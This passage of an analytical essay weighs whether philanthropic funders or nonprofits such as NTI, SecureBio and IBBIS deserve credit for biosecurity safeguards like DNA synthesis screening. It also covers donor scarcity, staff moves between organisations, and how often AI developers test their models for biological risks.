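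Supporters of this view can also cite people who moved between funders and nonprofits, but those moves went in both directions. Jaime Yassif moved from Open Philanthropy to NTI and co-wrote the paper on the Common Mechanism, so she could have brought the funder's ideas with her. Tessa Alexanian moved from IBBIS to Sentinel Bio and could take the nonprofit's ideas to a funder. The foundations in Elkind's study deliberately hired activists, and each group influenced the other. People in biosecurity also move between grantees. Donoughe, for example, left SecureBio to work at RAND. These moves are good evidence that the specialists know one another, but they don't show who originated the safeguards.

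The lack of other donors is a better argument. The 2010 proposals for open-source software and shared databases needed money that the industry's associations did not have. Sloan ended its biosecurity programme that year, and a decade passed before NTI's working group proposed the Common Mechanism. That gap suggests money and paid staff were harder to find than ideas.

The gap may also have had other causes. Concern about biological attacks had faded, and the industry may have thought the 2009 rules were good enough. By the 2020s there were more possible donors, including Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Sentinel Bio and the AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel, for example, have jointly funded a large study in which beginners attempt a laboratory procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. The argument that there were few other donors is therefore much stronger for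 NTI's work in 2017 than for SecureBio's in 2025.

### The case against

The age of the ideas weakens both the funders' and the nonprofits' claims to have originated them. If credit depends on being first, much of the credit for DNA screening belongs to Blue Heron, the companies that followed it and the officials who wrote the 2010 guidance. NTI and SecureDNA can claim particular improvements, such as a screening program that any company can run and a list of hazards whose contents stay hidden.

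Another argument that the nonprofits originated the safeguards is that much of their money was general support, which they could spend as they liked. Critics of philanthropy reply that a nonprofit may guess what its funder wants and do it without being asked. Elkind cites studies in which organisations neglected their own priorities in favour of a donor's. Grant pages could not reveal this influence, because the funder would have given no instruction to record.

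One test is whether a nonprofit continues the work when its funder loses interest. When Coefficient Giving gave detection of unknown pathogens a lower priority in 2026, SecureBio expanded its work on the subject with money from the OpenAI Foundation. But this is only one case, and SecureBio was lucky to find another rich donor at the right time. A nonprofit without one might have changed its plans to suit Coefficient.

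Nonprofits and funders both depend on others to adopt safeguards, since a screening program that no company installs protects nobody. If a funder, a nonprofit and an adopter are all necessary, each gets one-third of the credit, so the funder and the nonprofit together account for two-thirds.

Adopting a safeguard takes time and money, even when someone else has already built and paid for the tool. Tom Inglesby of the Hopkins centre told Chow that the most responsible AI companies were spending both on safety work that their competitors could skip, and he wanted the law to require it of everyone.

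The record of adoption in 2025 supports his view. Ho and Berg found that four of the eight developers they examined, including xAI, had published nothing to show whether they tested their models for biological risks. Four months earlier, xAI had acknowledged the VCT study in its draft policy.
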